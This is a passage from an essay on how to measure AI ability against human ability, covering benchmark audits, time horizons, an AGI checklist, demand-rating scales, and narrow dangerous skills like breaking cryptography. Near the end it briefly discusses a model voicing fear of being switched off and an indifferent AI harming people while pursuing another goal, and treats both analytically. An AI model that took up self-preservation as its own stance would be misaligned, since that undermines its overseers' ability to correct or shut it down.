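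*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. The original marking had rejected a model's answers to all 98. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to faults in the test, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47 to 79 percent.

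Corrections like these can also make a model look too good. If researchers check only the answers that were marked wrong, they will miss mistakes that the model and the answer key share. Shared mistakes are less likely in TheoPhysEval, where the answers are long numbers that are hard to match by chance, but two solvers who rely on the same faulty paper could still reach the same wrong answer.

A near-perfect score also means something different for a model than it would for a person. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. A person who solved 49 would be an extraordinary scholar, expected to make great discoveries. Yet AI agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a physicist must first find a good question and turn it into a calculation,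 while the test problems start at the calculation. In their experience, agents that have to propose new problems dwell on details that a person would find uninteresting, though they say they cannot quantify this and other researchers may have had different experiences. Gangloff makes a similar argument about AI in mathematics.

### Three ways to build a scale

One attempt to measure AI across many tasks uses human working time as the scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours, then estimated each model's chance of success on tasks of each length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled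 about every seven months since 2019.

Employers can make sense of this scale because they already pay for people's time, but it is easy to misread. The 50 minutes is how long a person needs, and the model may take far less. The figure applies only to tasks like the ones people were timed on, so it does not mean that the model can do half of everything that takes a person 50 minutes. If it did, a model with a 50-minute horizon should almost never fail to count nine blocks correctly, since a person can do that in a few seconds. The times also depend on who does the work. On some tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A problem that nobody has solved, such as the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, has no human working time.

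Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead drew on human psychology in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper uses a standard theory of human abilities to choose ten areas, such as mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent.

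*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a precise comparison group and a century of experience in building such tests, but notes that the definition does not settle whether answering prompts is enough. The total is harder to defend than the separate scores. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights let a system earn points for speed even if it cannot store any new memories. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing memories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that a formula could give a low overall score to any system that is incompetent at something important. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores instead of adding them would do this, giving it a total of zero. Neither total is the correct one, and the same is true of any choice of weights.

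The checklist also has a maximum score for mathematics, which GPT-5 reached in 2025, so even a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher. This limit suits a definition based on what an educated adult can do, but the score cannot show how far a system exceeds people in one area, which may matter most for its risks.

A third approach is to rate what each task requires, without using people's scores on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described increasing levels of demand on 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. They had GPT-4o use these descriptions to rate 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile, which has no total score,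 predicted success on unfamiliar kinds of task better than the methods they compared it with.

This approach still depends on people, who chose the 18 scales largely from ideas about human thinking, and on the AI model that did the rating. But its mistakes are easier to find. If counting blocks rated low on every scale and a model still failed at it, researchers would know that the task requires something of the model that the scales leave out, and they could add a scale for it. On METR's scale, the same failure would look like bad luck, and on the checklist it would only lower the score for vision.

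Working time is the first measure to consider when judging whether a model could take over a programmer's work. The checklist is better suited to judging how closely a model resembles an educated adult, and the ratings of demands seem most promising for predicting how it will do on a new kind of task.

### Overlooking a dangerous ability

A poor yardstick can do more harm when people use it to judge danger. An AI system may need only one dangerous ability to do great damage, and its failures at other tasks are weak evidence about whether it has that ability. Yet someone who has seen a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that AI is too stupid to be a serious threat. This would be a fair inference about a person, since someone who cannot count letters is very unlikely to break into a bank's computers.

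Cryptography is an especially clear example of how one narrow ability could cause widespread harm. Encryption protects data by forcing an attacker to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a large number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than working out which two primes produce 3,233. For primes of about 300 digits, no publicly known method of finding them is fast enough on an ordinary computer. Anyone who found a fast method could use it against everyone whose encryption relied on the same problem, even if they were good at nothing else.

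While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They announced this on 5 December 2026 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They informed the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than planned. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. According to the Financial Times, the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard version of the RSA algorithm.

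Finding such a weakness is a narrow ability, since it requires no skill at counting blocks, judging people or running a company. But it could have wide effects because so many systems share the same few algorithms. The weaknesses would be just as real if the models that found them could not count, though nobody outside the companies knows how well these unreleased models do on easy tasks.

Schneider's warning that people who wait for humanlike AI may be caught off guard applies here. Suppose a government regulated AI strictly only once a system scored 100 percent on the checklist in *A Definition of AGI*. A model with no long-term memory could never score above 90 percent, so the rules would not apply to it even if it could break encryption. A rule for any system able to find serious weaknesses in encryption would cover it, whatever its other scores. But such rules require someone to think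 of each danger in advance. Overall measures can still help by showing when a model is so much stronger than earlier ones that it needs new tests.

Childish mistakes may lead people to underestimate such dangers, but the experiments on trust do not show this. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for forecasts about school mathematics, not about how dangerous the system was. To test the idea, researchers could show some people a model's silly mistakes and others its ordinary answers, then ask both groups how likely the model was to find a flaw in a bank's security.

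### Trust and fear beyond the evidence

A brilliant result can instead lead people to trust a model too much. After the Riemann proof, someone might let the same model check a contract or a drug dose without supervision. The experiments support this worry for school mathematics, where people expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems. They do not show that a famous proof leads doctors or lawyers to stop checking a model's work.

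The proof is only indirect evidence about whether the model can manipulate people expertly or design a weapon, though someone who hears of it might conclude that the model must have such abilities. Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as the Epoch index reflects, so a model that is much better at mathematics than its predecessor is probably better at many other things too, including some dangerous ones. This correlation doesn't show whether the model is better at them than people.

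Fear also depends on what people think a system wants. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI would have human motives. His example was old science-fiction magazine covers that showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, which a giant insect would perceive just as a man does. People make the same mistake when they suppose that a powerful AI would resent its makers or want to rule, just because a person in its position might.

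Yudkowsky applied this to hopes as well as fears. He imagined someone arguing that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. That conclusion doesn't follow without a reason for the system to build them. Predictions that a very intelligent machine will naturally be kind, or naturally rebel, have the same gap. He still saw a danger, since a system with no feelings about people might harm them in pursuit of some other goal.

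He wrote this before modern language models, which complicate the argument because they learn from human writing. That writing is full of ambition, resentment and kindness, so a model is more likely than a system designed from scratch to act in ways that look human. But a model that writes "I am afraid of being switched off" may only be continuing a familiar kind of story. Its behaviour in many different situations, including ones where nobody has mentioned fear, is much better evidence of what it will do next.

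Yudkowsky's chapter also contains a version of the single-scale view. He argued that people place a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds. An AI could therefore seem stupid for years and then suddenly appear to overtake everyone. This is a useful warning about how fast a single ability can pass the human range. But models have overtaken most people at proofs and still trail them at counting blocks, so there may be no single moment at which AI overtakes people.

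### Where comparison with people is still necessary

One could reply that people have to compare AI with themselves, despite the problems. An employer thinking of replacing a worker with AI must know how well the worker does the job. When courts decide whether someone was negligent, they often ask what a reasonable person or a competent professional would have done. If a hospital relies on an AI system's wrong diagnosis, a judge may need to know whether a good doctor would have caught the mistake.

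This is right, but these questions are about performance in a particular job, so answering them doesn't require ranking whole minds. Comparing error rates is not enough to answer them either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 invoices and a model makes 5. A supervisor who has spent years looking for human mistakes catches 8 of the clerk's but only 1 of the model's, because the model's are so unusual. The company then sends out 2 wrong invoices if it uses the clerk and 4 if it uses the model. It would have to redesign its checks to benefit from the model's lower error rate.

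A second opinion is useful in medicine because two doctors who examine a patient separately may make different mistakes. Asking the same model twice is less useful, since Pushkin and Abbé found that a model can repeatedly make the same error at the same point. They also found that different models struggled with different moves, which suggests that a second model might be a better check, although they tested the models only on a puzzle.

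The ability to do a job well does not make a system responsible for it. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence, pay damages or go to prison. If a model does her calculations, courts still have to decide whether she, her employer or the developer is liable, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than she would.
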